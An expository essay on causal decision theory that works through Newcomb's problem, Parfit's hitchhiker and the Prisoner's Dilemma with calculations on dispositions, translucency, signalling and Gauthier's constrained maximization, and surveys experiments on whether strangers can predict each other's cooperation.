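# Transparency, signalling and self-modification in causal decision theory

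## What does causal decision theory advise when others can predict you?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that a rational agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, after Robert Nozick published a puzzle in 1969 about a person whose choice someone else has already predicted. Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle.

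In most decisions, nobody predicts what the agent will do, or the prediction makes no difference, and CDT then usually gives the same advice as its rivals. Problems arise when other people can predict what the agent will do and treat her accordingly. If others can tell that someone breaks her promises whenever she would benefit, nobody will rely on them, and she may lose far more from that than she could ever gain by breaking one. An agent who accepts CDT can foresee this loss as well as anyone, but philosophers disagree about what she can do to avoid it.

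### The rule

Like its rivals, CDT ranks acts by expected utility, an average of the values of the possible outcomes in which likelier outcomes weigh more. The theory has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. David Lewis's, from 1981, is the easiest to work with:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K & A)

Here A is an act, and each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. P(K) is her degree of belief in that account, U(K & A) is the value to her of doing A if the account is true, and the sum runs over all the accounts she thinks possible. Because P(K) is not conditional on A, she gives each account the same probability whichever act she is considering.

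The two main rival theories relax this in different ways. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or anyone predicts it.

Holding the background fixed is often clearly right. The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, which ultimately rejects CDT, gives an example in its favour. A fortune-teller's palm readings reliably match how people's lives turn out, and a surgeon offers to give you a lucky palm for $10. The surgery would not change your destiny, so you would pay for it only if you mistook a sign of good fortune for a cause of it. If a good destiny is worth $100 to you, a bad one is worth $10, and the two are equally likely, you would average $45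 with the surgery ($90 or nothing) and $55 without it ($100 or $10).

### Four cases

**Newcomb's problem** is Nozick's puzzle, named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, or left it empty if he expected her to two-box.

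Let p be her probability that the opaque box is full. Her act cannot change what is in it, so CDT uses the same p for both options. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) adds that a CDT agent and the predictor can both work out that she will two-box, so she should expect the opaque box to be empty. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, she puts p at about 0.01. She then compares $10,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

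In the **transparent version**, she can see into both boxes. The predictor puts in the million if and only if he expects her to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose she sees both full. This only simplifies CDT's calculation, since p is now 1. She can have $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000, so she takes both. EDT agrees with CDT here, because her choice gives her no further evidence about contents she can already see.

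**Parfit's hitchhiker** comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a reward for taking him home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. As a result, he spends the night in the desert. In Yudkowsky and Soares's later version, the agent will die if the driver leaves her, the fare is $1,000 from a cash machine in town, and the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If death counts as 0 and rescue as 1,000,000, a rescued agent who pays ends with 999,000.

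Once she is in town, the rescue has already happened. Paying leaves her with 999,000 and keeping the money leaves her with 1,000,000, so under CDT she should not pay. She can work this out in advance, while she is still in the desert. Parfit argued that she cannot then simply decide to keep her word, because a person cannot decide to do what she knows she will not do. If she knows how she will reason in town, she cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver can tell.

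The last case is the **one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma**. Two players who cannot communicate each choose, once, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Let p now be the agent's probability that the other player cooperates. Her expected payoff is 2p if she cooperates and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of p, so CDT recommends it. Two CDT agents therefore get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

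Lewis pointed out in 1979 that each player in such a dilemma can face a Newcomb problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows the parallel by writing the payoffs with two quantities. You gain m if the other player cooperates, and a further t if you defect. Setting m to 1,000,000 and t to 1,000 gives Newcomb's problem, while setting m to 2 and t to 1 gives the dilemma just described. The bare dilemma has no predictor, however. If the players are strangers who know nothing of each other, his move is not connected to the sort of person she is, and she loses no trust by defecting. The connection appears when the players are near-copies who reason alike, or when one can read the other.

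### What a disposition is worth

One can ask which disposition is best, as well as which act. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Its ex ante value is what an agent who has it can expect to receive, judged before anyone has predicted or read her.

That value depends on how well others can read her. Let a reader's accuracy, a, be the probability that he classifies her correctly, whichever disposition she has. In Newcomb's problem, a committed one-boxer finds the million with probability a, so her disposition is worth 1,000,000a. A two-boxer gets $1,001,000 when the predictor misreads her and $1,000 when he reads her correctly, so her disposition is worth 1,001,000(1 − a) + 1,000a. The one-boxing disposition is worth more when a exceeds 0.5005. For the hitchhiker, a disposition to pay is worth 999,000a and a disposition not to pay is worth 1,000,000(1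 − a), so the disposition to pay is worth more when a exceeds about 0.50025.

| Case | Value of the disposition to one-box, pay or cooperate | Value of the opposite disposition | The two values when a = 0.99 | Accuracy at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 1,000,000a | 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a | 990,000 and 11,000 | 0.5005 |
| Transparent boxes | 999,000a + 1,000 | 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a | 990,010 and 11,000 | about 0.50025 |
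| Hitchhiker | 999,000a | 1,000,000 − 1,000,000a | 989,010 and 10,000 | about 0.50025 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a reader | 2a | 3 − 2a | 1.98 and 1.02 | 0.75 |

The row for transparent boxes assumes that an agent who sees an empty box takes the $1,000. Each entry is therefore 1,000 higher than the hitchhiker's, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the two cases are essentially the same. The threshold for these two cases is slightly lower than for the ordinary Newcomb problem because a one-boxer who cannot see into the box gives up the $1,000 even when the predictor has misread her and left the box empty, while the hitchhiker pays only if someone has rescued her.

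These thresholds are close to 0.5 because the sacrifice is a thousandth of the prize. The article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the same point without algebra, saying that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces is enough to raise the problem. At an accuracy of 0.6, the disposition to pay is worth 599,400 and the disposition not to pay is worth 400,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the sacrifice is half the prize, so the predictor has to be right three times in four.

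Unlike the others, the last row also assumes that the other player cooperates exactly when he takes her for a cooperator. The predictor and the driver respond to what they read by stipulation, but the other player faces a dilemma of his own, and defecting gets him 1 more whatever she does. He therefore needs some reason to reward a cooperator beyond the fact that he can read her.

A single accuracy figure also hides how much more often the box is full for one-boxers than for two-boxers. This difference determines whether an agent gains by becoming a one-boxer, and in Newcomb's problem it has to exceed a tenth of a percentage point. A predictor can have a good track record without meeting even that threshold. If 99 in 100 people are two-boxers, a predictor who writes "two-boxer" for everyone will be right 99 per cent of the time, but nobody could gain anything by becoming a one-boxer. The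 99 per cent in the usual version of the problem therefore has to mean that the predictor would probably have noticed if the agent had been different.

The table shows that at any accuracy above the threshold, it is best to be disposed to perform an act that is irrational according to CDT. People without this disposition do worse on average because others correctly predict that they will follow CDT. Their worse results are the complaint behind the taunt "why ain'cha rich?"

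### Transparency and translucency

Parfit called his stranded driver transparent, and the word has become a standard term for the extreme case: others can tell for certain how an agent is disposed to act, so a is 1. The philosopher David Gauthier, who wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational, relied on something weaker. As Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports the argument, people are "translucent": when they negotiate, they sometimes cannot conceal what they really intend. Others then judge them better than by chance but not for certain, and a lies somewhere between one half and 1. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, treats translucency as a matter of degree, with parameters that measure it. (In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, it is the boxes that one can see through. The agent may be no more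 than translucent.)

Whether an agent is transparent or translucent affects who gets to face the choice. A transparent hitchhiker who would not pay never reaches the town, and a transparent two-boxer never sees a full box, so neither has occasion to follow CDT's advice for those situations. If the agents are translucent, a few such people get through by luck, and they do best of all. A hitchhiker whom the driver misreads, for example, keeps the full 1,000,000. A translucent agent therefore has to weigh the chance of going undetected against the chance of detection, using the calculations above.

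How transparent real agents are is an empirical question. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) observe that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracular predictors, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights. But someone who can read all of a program's code may still be unable to predict what it will do.

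### Which way the influence runs

All four cases, once the Prisoner's Dilemma includes a reader, unfold in the same order:

**disposition forms → others read the agent → others act → the agent acts**

| Case | Disposition forms | Others read the agent | Others act | The agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, either version | She becomes a one-boxer or a two-boxer | The predictor studies her | He fills the box or leaves it empty | She takes one box or both |
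| Hitchhiker | She becomes someone who would or would not pay | The driver watches her promise | He takes her or leaves her | She pays or keeps the money |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a reader | She becomes a cooperator or a defector | The other player sizes her up | He cooperates or defects | She cooperates or defects |

Her disposition causes both the reading and the act, which is why they match. The act doesn't influence anything that came before it. CDT counts only the effects of the present choice, so when she finally acts, all she can still affect is whether she gets the $1,000, or the one extra point in the dilemma.

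MacDermott and colleagues draw this as a graph in which one arrow leads from the agent's decision rule to her decision and another path leads from the rule to the prediction. CDT evaluates an act by setting the decision directly and cutting the arrow from the rule to the decision. The imagined act then carries no information about what sort of agent she is or what the predictor saw. EDT keeps the arrow, so the act is evidence about the rule, and through it about the prediction. FDT intervenes on the rule itself, so both the prediction and the act change with it.

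"Forward" here means from cause to effect, and acting earlier is not enough to have an effect. If the other prisoner moves an hour after the agent but learns nothing of what she did, her act has no influence on his, and CDT ignores any match between them. Capraro and Halpern (2019) use "translucent" for players who believe that a switch from one strategy to another may itself be visible to the others. A CDT agent has to take such a leak into account because her choice causes it. Gauthier's translucency concerns a disposition that others have read before the agent chooses, so CDT gives it no weight at the moment of choice.

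The verdict changes if the agent chooses earlier, while her disposition is still forming. Her choice can then influence the reading, the filling of the box and the driver's decision, so the same formula favours becoming someone who one-boxes or pays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. These two verdicts are consistent because they concern different choices at different times. The agent still has a practical problem, because she has reason to acquire a disposition that, according to CDT, she should override when the time comes to act.

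A CDT agent in this position has several options. She can signal, by doing something observable that changes what others believe about her type or future conduct. She can adopt a cooperative disposition and maintain, with Gauthier, that acting on it is rational even when defecting would leave her better off. She can bind herself in advance, so that she has no choice left to make in town. She can re-examine the causal story and ask whether CDT would already favour cooperation if her disposition counted as a cause. She can change her preferences so that she wants to pay the driver. She can rewrite her decision rule and stop being a CDT agent, perhaps by adopting something like FDT. If others can read her like a program, she can publish a commitment to cooperate with anyone who has made a matching commitment. For a hitchhiker, any of these must be in place before the driver decides.

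## When is it enough to signal that you will cooperate?

The stranded hitchhiker's simplest option is to convince the driver that she will pay. If she succeeds, he takes her to town, and she doesn't have to change her preferences or her decision rule. Once she is there, though, she may do best by keeping the money. So even a signal that others believe may give a CDT agent no reason to do what she signalled.

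People can learn what someone intends from statements that don't themselves lower her payoff, from actions that do, and from signs she gives unintentionally. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is convenient for comparing these, with the same payoffs as before (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator).

### Promises that cost nothing

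Suppose the players can exchange messages before they choose, but nobody can enforce what they say. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. A CDT agent gets 2 more if the other player cooperates, whether she cooperates herself (2 instead of 0) or defects (3 instead of 1). She would therefore promise to cooperate whether or not she meant it. If the other player knows this, he learns nothing from her promise. Even if he believes it, she still gets 1 more by defecting.

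The GTEMO Lab, a research group, describes on an undated web page an experiment in which free signals had almost no effect. Players cooperated 35.3 per cent of the time after their opponent had signalled cooperation, and 36.4 per cent after a signal of defection. The lab takes this as confirmation of the standard theory, but that theory also predicts that nobody cooperates, and these players cooperated more than a third of the time.

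Promises raise cooperation much more when people make them face to face. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) had 334 people in Amsterdam play a one-shot dilemma with payoffs four times those used here. Of those who chose before meeting their partner, 21 per cent cooperated. A silent ten-second meeting before the choice raised this only slightly. A third group talked for two minutes but could not make promises or say anything else that either choice could turn into a lie, and 43 per cent cooperated. When people could talk freely for two minutes, most promised to cooperate, most of those kept their word, and cooperation rose to 77 per cent. He, Offerman and van de Ven estimate that about 74 per cent of the overall increase came from people recognising cooperative partners, and the other 26 per cent from the commitment that a promise creates.

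A promise can only create a commitment in someone who minds breaking it. Lying makes her feel worse, so her message is no longer cheap talk. If she would give up more than 1 point to avoid the guilt of breaking her promise, CDT recommends cooperating after she has made it, because the guilt is an effect of defecting. An agent who feels no guilt has a reason to make the promise but none to keep it.

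A promise can also change what happens to someone who breaks it. In *Promises and Punishment*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) study hold-up problems, in which one person has to invest before another decides how to treat her, with an added option to punish. They conjecture that a message sent before play raises the recipient's expectations, and that people whose expectations are not met become angry enough to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off. A CDT agent who foresees this should take the likely punishment into account when deciding whether to break her promise. This requires that the victim be able to respond, which he cannot do in the one-shot dilemma.

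### Signals that cost something

Suppose the other player will trust an agent only if she first spends something where he can see it. An honest player, who cooperates if he trusts her and defects otherwise, gains 1 from his trust, because she gets 2 instead of 1. A faker, who defects either way, gains 2, because she gets 3 instead of 1. If the signal costs both of them the same, it cannot tell him which is which:

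| Cost of the signal to each type | Honest player (gains 1 from trust) | Faker (gains 2 from trust) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Sends it | Sends it |
| Between 1 and 2 | Does not send it | Sends it |
| More than 2 | Does not send it | Does not send it |

In the middle row the signal is worse than useless, since only fakers find it worth sending. (If the honest player would cooperate even without his trust, it is worth 2 to her as well, and an equal cost still cannot separate them.)

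In the hitchhiker case too, a faker would always be willing to spend a little more than an honest person on looking honest, because rescue is worth 1,000,000 to someone who won't pay and 999,000 to someone who will. To separate honest players from fakers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a signal has to lower the honest player's payoff by less than 1 and the faker's by more than 2. A reference from a former business partner might do this. Someone who dealt fairly with the partner can get one with a phone call, while someone who cheated him would have to forge it.

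Even a reliable signal of this kind gives a CDT agent no reason to cooperate. By the time she chooses, she can't recover what she gave up to send it, and she still gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting. The signal identifies people who were going to cooperate for some other reason, such as a dislike of cheating. An agent who follows CDT and cares only about the payoffs in the table is a faker, and a signal that separates the types will distinguish her from the cooperators. Sending a signal can give her a reason to cooperate if it also changes her later payoffs, as when she hands over a deposit that she loses by defecting, but then she is binding herself as well as signalling.

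### When the players will meet again

Repetition changes CDT's advice because the act is now a signal too. What she does today affects how her partner treats her tomorrow.

Suppose that he cooperates until she defects once, and then defects in every later round. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight she gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. If she always cooperates, she gets 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. If she defects now, she gets 3 once and at most 1 per round afterwards, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

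2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) give the general condition that cooperation benefits an agent only if the future exchanges it protects are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. An agent whose situation meets this condition has a reason to cooperate, and not merely to look cooperative, because her partner responds to the cooperation itself.

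The prospect of repeated dealings can also make the costly signals of the previous section work. Suppose a client expects to stay with a supplier and has a discount factor of 0.9. If trust means mutual cooperation and distrust means mutual defection, trust is worth 1 per round to her, or 10 in all. A client who plans to cheat once and leave still gains only 2. A signal that lowers either client's payoff by 5 will now separate them. This may be one reason people travel a long way for business meetings. He et al. suggest that the expense can show how much a person values the meeting.

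The argument depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they do know, a CDT agent will defect in that round, because nothing she does then can affect later rounds. If both players expect this, cooperating in the round before can't affect what happens in the last one, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The hitchhiker is in the last round as soon as she reaches town, unless the driver can tell other people what she did.

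In practice people are often unsure whether they will meet again. Delton and colleagues ran simulations in which agents had to decide whether to cooperate without knowing whether an encounter was one-off. Generosity in one-off encounters evolved as a by-product, because agents lost much more by mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting than by making the opposite mistake. The payoffs used here have the same asymmetry. With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting gains 1 now, while losing a cooperative partner forfeits 9 in future payoffs. A CDT agent whose partner will start by cooperating either way should therefore cooperate whenever she thinks the relationship has more than a one-in-nine chance of continuing.

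Real players follow this logic only roughly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with robot opponents, people sometimes cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and a significant proportion always defect in repeated ones where cooperation could have benefited them. In a review, Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) find that theoretical models are good at describing when people cooperate, but less successful at predicting which strategies people use in games with no fixed end.

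### Choices that leak before the other player moves

A one-shot game can have something of the same structure if the agent's choice becomes visible while her partner can still react. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a larger amount p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If the other firm would otherwise refrain but will sue in response to a leak, suing is worth r − εp on average, compared with 0 for restraint. Restraint is therefore better when εp > r. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 and the other player's defection lowers it by 2, so cooperating is better if the probability of a leak is above one half, and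 she is indifferent at exactly one half.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, apply the idea to experiments on cooperation and allow for doubt about the partner. In their version of the dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. A player who intends to cooperate believes that her partner will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switches to defection, he will notice with probability α and defect in return. If she cooperates, she expects βb − c. If she defects, she gets b only when he was going to cooperate and fails to notice, so she expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperation is better exactly when

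αβb > c.

Here b is 2 and c is 1, so αβ has to exceed 0.5. If she is sure her partner would otherwise cooperate, a leak probability just over 0.5 is enough. If she thinks the probability that he would is 0.8, the leak probability has to exceed 0.625. If she thinks it is 0.5 or less, cooperating is no better even when a leak is certain.

CDT counts this leak because her switch causes it, but would ignore an earlier reading of her disposition. Suppose he is watching her face as she decides, and would notice a switch to defection with probability 0.8. Defecting then gets her 3 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, an average of 1.4, so she should cooperate and get 2. Now suppose he judged her disposition yesterday, with the same reliability, and sealed his move in an envelope. Nothing she does today can change his move, and she gains 1 by defecting whichever move he chose, so CDT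 recommends that she defect.

Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker case are both like the envelope, so translucency about the present choice cannot help with either.

The formal theory leaves open whether a leak is causal. Halpern and Pass let each player hold beliefs about what the others would do if she switched strategies, and they put almost no restrictions on those beliefs. They considered modelling leaks as extra moves in the game, but then each player could respond to the other's response without end. It would also be unclear what "intending" an act meant if players could still revise it. Their main result is that common belief in rationality, when it extends to what would happen if a player switched, rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst payoff of some alternative. The same test then applies to the strategies that remain. Defection survives this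 test, and so does cooperation, because cooperation can yield 2 and defection can yield as little as 1.

A CDT agent can use the theory only when she believes that her switching would cause the other player to switch. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that their model can also describe "quasi-magical thinking", in which people reason as if their own choice influenced someone else's while knowing that it doesn't. They mention this when discussing an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 90 per cent of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63 per cent did when they didn't. Their model fits this result, since a leak cannot affect a choice that is already known. But the result would be the same if the players who cooperated were thinking quasi-magically, in which case their cooperation was a mistake according to CDT.

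The model also correctly predicts that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays more. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini 2016) reports on four one-shot games that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent as this payoff increased, whereas an opaque CDT agent who cared only about money would have defected in all four games. However, concern for other people's welfare would produce a similar pattern, and Capraro and Halpern do not claim that translucency is the only explanation. They also admit that people play most laboratory games anonymously over computers, where no tell can reach the other player. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into this setting, where those beliefs are arguably inappropriate. There is some evidence for this,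 such as the finding that liars tend to overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. But a CDT agent with accurate beliefs would know that α was 0 in such an experiment and would defect.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) proposed a reason why honest people might be recognisable. A blush can embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but being known as a person who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Parfit's driver suffers because his blush reveals that he would not pay. His transparency would have saved him if he had also been the kind of person who would feel terrible about not paying.

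In Frank's theory, emotions such as guilt and sympathy make people want to keep agreements even when breaking them would serve their narrow self-interest. These emotions also show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to produce at will. An article in Prospect magazine illustrates this with marriage. Leaving a sick or injured partner might be in someone's interest, but people's feelings prevent them from doing so, and this lets couples rely on each other in bad times.

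This signal could meet the condition worked out above. A sincere person makes the display with almost no effort, while a faker has to act it convincingly. The sincere person also has a reason to cooperate under CDT, because defecting would make her feel guilty. But that reason depends on her feelings. CDT gives someone who lacks them no such reason, though it may give her a reason to want them. Whether she could acquire them on purpose is a separate question.

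The main difficulty is explaining why the signal stays honest. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) note in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that if sincere people do well because of a particular smile, any mutation that let defectors produce the same smile as easily would spread. Deceivers and those trying to detect them could then end up in an arms race. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Frank argued in 1988 that natural selection should favour more scrutiny the more harm comes from meeting a cheat. By the same reasoning, it should favour more deception the more cheats stand to gain. Neither side has to win, and Manson and colleagues mention the possibility of a lasting mixture of frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation.

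### Is everyday life full of Newcomb problems?

Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, claims that problems like Newcomb's are common in ordinary life, because people constantly reveal information about how they will decide and others act on it. Others' predictions don't have to be nearly perfect, since a driver who predicts only slightly better than chance is enough to create the hitchhiker's problem. If Soares is right, CDT goes wrong in job interviews, friendships and business deals.

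A correlation between what others notice about someone and what she later does is not enough to make a case like Newcomb's. In the smoking lesion, a standard example, a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but nobody would avoid it by deciding not to smoke. Trust could work the same way. Someone who cares little about honesty may talk in a way that makes others distrust her, and she may also cheat. If people are responding to her values, and she would have had those values whatever decision rule she used, a different rule would not have made them trust her.

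Suppose a nervous job candidate knows that bold candidates do better. Resolving to be bold could help her if interviewers can see whether she has made that resolution, but not if they see only how much she minds people laughing at her. For the resolution to help, the interviewers, like Newcomb's predictor, would have to notice if her disposition had been different.

Many everyday cases also fall outside Soares's claim for the opposite reason. People who cheat lose friends afterwards, and people who are about to cheat may show it in time for others to protect themselves. In both situations the agent's act causes the bad treatment, so CDT already advises against cheating. Soares's claim applies only to the remaining cases, where others have read the agent's disposition beforehand, have already acted on it, and will never find out what she did. How common these cases are depends partly on how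 well people can read one another.

### Can strangers predict each other's choices?

Frank tested this in 1993 with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Ninety-nine people talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the others. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, the same as in the game used here. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance.

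Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications. They measured the accuracy of predictions with an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the predictions were no better than chance, and a ratio of 2 means the odds of predicting cooperation were twice as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected.

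| Study | Players | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) | 99 | 198 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | Reported as above chance |
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) | 158 | 158 | 10 minutes, pairs | Reported as above chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, groups of 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
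| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, groups of 3 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, groups of 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
| All six combined | | | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

The results varied a lot between studies. The highest ratio comes from the one study in which players would later learn each other's decisions, so reputation may have mattered there. Sparks and colleagues left out players who openly said they would defect, because partners always believed them and counting them would have made the predictions look better.

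If a reader is equally good at recognising cooperators and defectors, an odds ratio of 2.19 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.60. That is easily enough to make it worth being the sort of hitchhiker who pays, but it is well below the 0.75 needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even the best of these studies reaches only about 0.67. The players also leaned towards predicting cooperation, but this does not help, because the cooperative disposition is worth more in this game only if partners predict cooperation from cooperators at least 50 percentage points more often than from defectors. An odds ratio of 2.19 allows a difference of at most 19 points, however the errors are divided between cooperators and defectors.

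Manson and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They put 105 students into same-sex groups of three strangers and had them chat for ten minutes, without telling them that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow. In the game, 66 per cent of decisions were to cooperate. The players guessed correctly how their partners had treated them in 109 cases out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. Guessing "cooperate" every time would have made them right in 136. Most seem to have projected their own behaviour onto others, since about 87 per cent of the guesses matched what the guesser had done to that person. Crossed arms, leaning back and touching the face or hands did not predict defection, although an earlier experiment had linked them to selfish play.

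The results may differ because the players had different things to detect. Players who know that a game is coming can form plans, make promises and lie about them during the conversation. Manson's students had no such plans, so their partners could judge only their lasting traits. This suggests that people are better at noticing an intention to cheat than at judging character. Sparks and colleagues also found tentative signs that spotting cheats mattered more than signalling good intentions. But Manson and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which strangers predicted each other's choices with some success after an unannounced game, although in one of them only people with high general trust succeeded. None of these experiments shows whether a person who changed her disposition would come across differently.

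If people mainly detect each other's plans, a CDT agent would do well to plan to cooperate for as long as the conversation lasts. But in the experiments the players stopped talking before they chose, so the other player could not detect a later change of mind. The agent would therefore have every reason to defect once she was alone. If she foresees this during the conversation, she is in the position of Parfit's driver, trying to form a sincere intention to do something she knows she will not do.

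## If a cooperative disposition pays, is it rational to act on it?

A hitchhiker who believes it would be irrational to pay once she reaches town will find it hard to sincerely promise to pay. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier denied that paying would be irrational. He argued that if a person does better by being disposed to cooperate, it is rational for her to cooperate when the time comes, even if she could gain by defecting. If he is right, the hitchhiker can promise honestly without binding herself or changing what she wants.

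His argument makes two claims. The first is that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with others of the same kind, because such a person can expect to do better. The second is that when a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. CDT is compatible with the first claim, since acquiring a disposition can have good effects, and arithmetic can show whether it does. The second claim contradicts CDT, which evaluates each act by its own effects.

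### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does what benefits her most. A constrained maximizer is prepared to do her part in an arrangement that benefits everyone if she thinks the others are likely enough to do theirs. According to Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), the constrained maximizer decides by comparing what she expects from cooperating with what she would get if nobody cooperated, and ignores what she could get by defecting alone.

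Suppose a constrained maximizer plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and let x be her probability that the other player will cooperate. Her expected payoff from cooperating is 2x and mutual defection would give her 1, so she cooperates if x is above one half. A straightforward maximizer defects whatever x is. The constrained maximizer doesn't knowingly let anyone exploit her, because she defects against people she expects to defect.

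### When does the disposition pay?

Suppose everyone is transparent and people meet at random. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers among the people an agent might meet. A constrained maximizer gets 2 from each of them and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1 + r. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from everyone. The constrained maximizer therefore does better as long as there are any others like her.

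Gauthier also gave a version of the argument for translucent people, who sometimes misread each other. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained maximizer he meets. In all other encounters both players defect and get 1.

A constrained maximizer then averages 1 + p when she meets one of her own kind and 1 − q when she meets a straightforward maximizer. Her overall expectation is

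r(1 + p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from his own kind. From a constrained maximizer he gets 3 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2q. His overall expectation is

r(1 + 2q) + (1 − r) = 1 + 2rq.

The constrained maximizer does better when rp is greater than (1 + r)q, which is the same as

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a constrained maximizer expects 1.3 and a straightforward maximizer 1.2. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, the same values of p and q give a constrained maximizer 0.9 and a straightforward maximizer 1.04.

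Franssen refines the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, which can happen when only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other. With the payoffs used here, this helps the argument a little, because the exploiter's 3 and the exploited player's 0 average 1.5, while mutual defection would give each player 1. Suppose each constrained maximizer classifies the other player correctly with probability a, and that when two of them meet, their classifications are independent. Constrained maximization then does better when a/(1 − a) is greater than 1 + 1/r.

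| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q has to exceed | Accuracy (a) has to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 0.92 |
| 1/100 | 101 | 0.99 |

The threshold rises without limit as r falls, because when constrained maximizers are rare, each one meets few others to cooperate with and many people who might exploit her. The first person to adopt the disposition can only lose by it, unless she never mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one.

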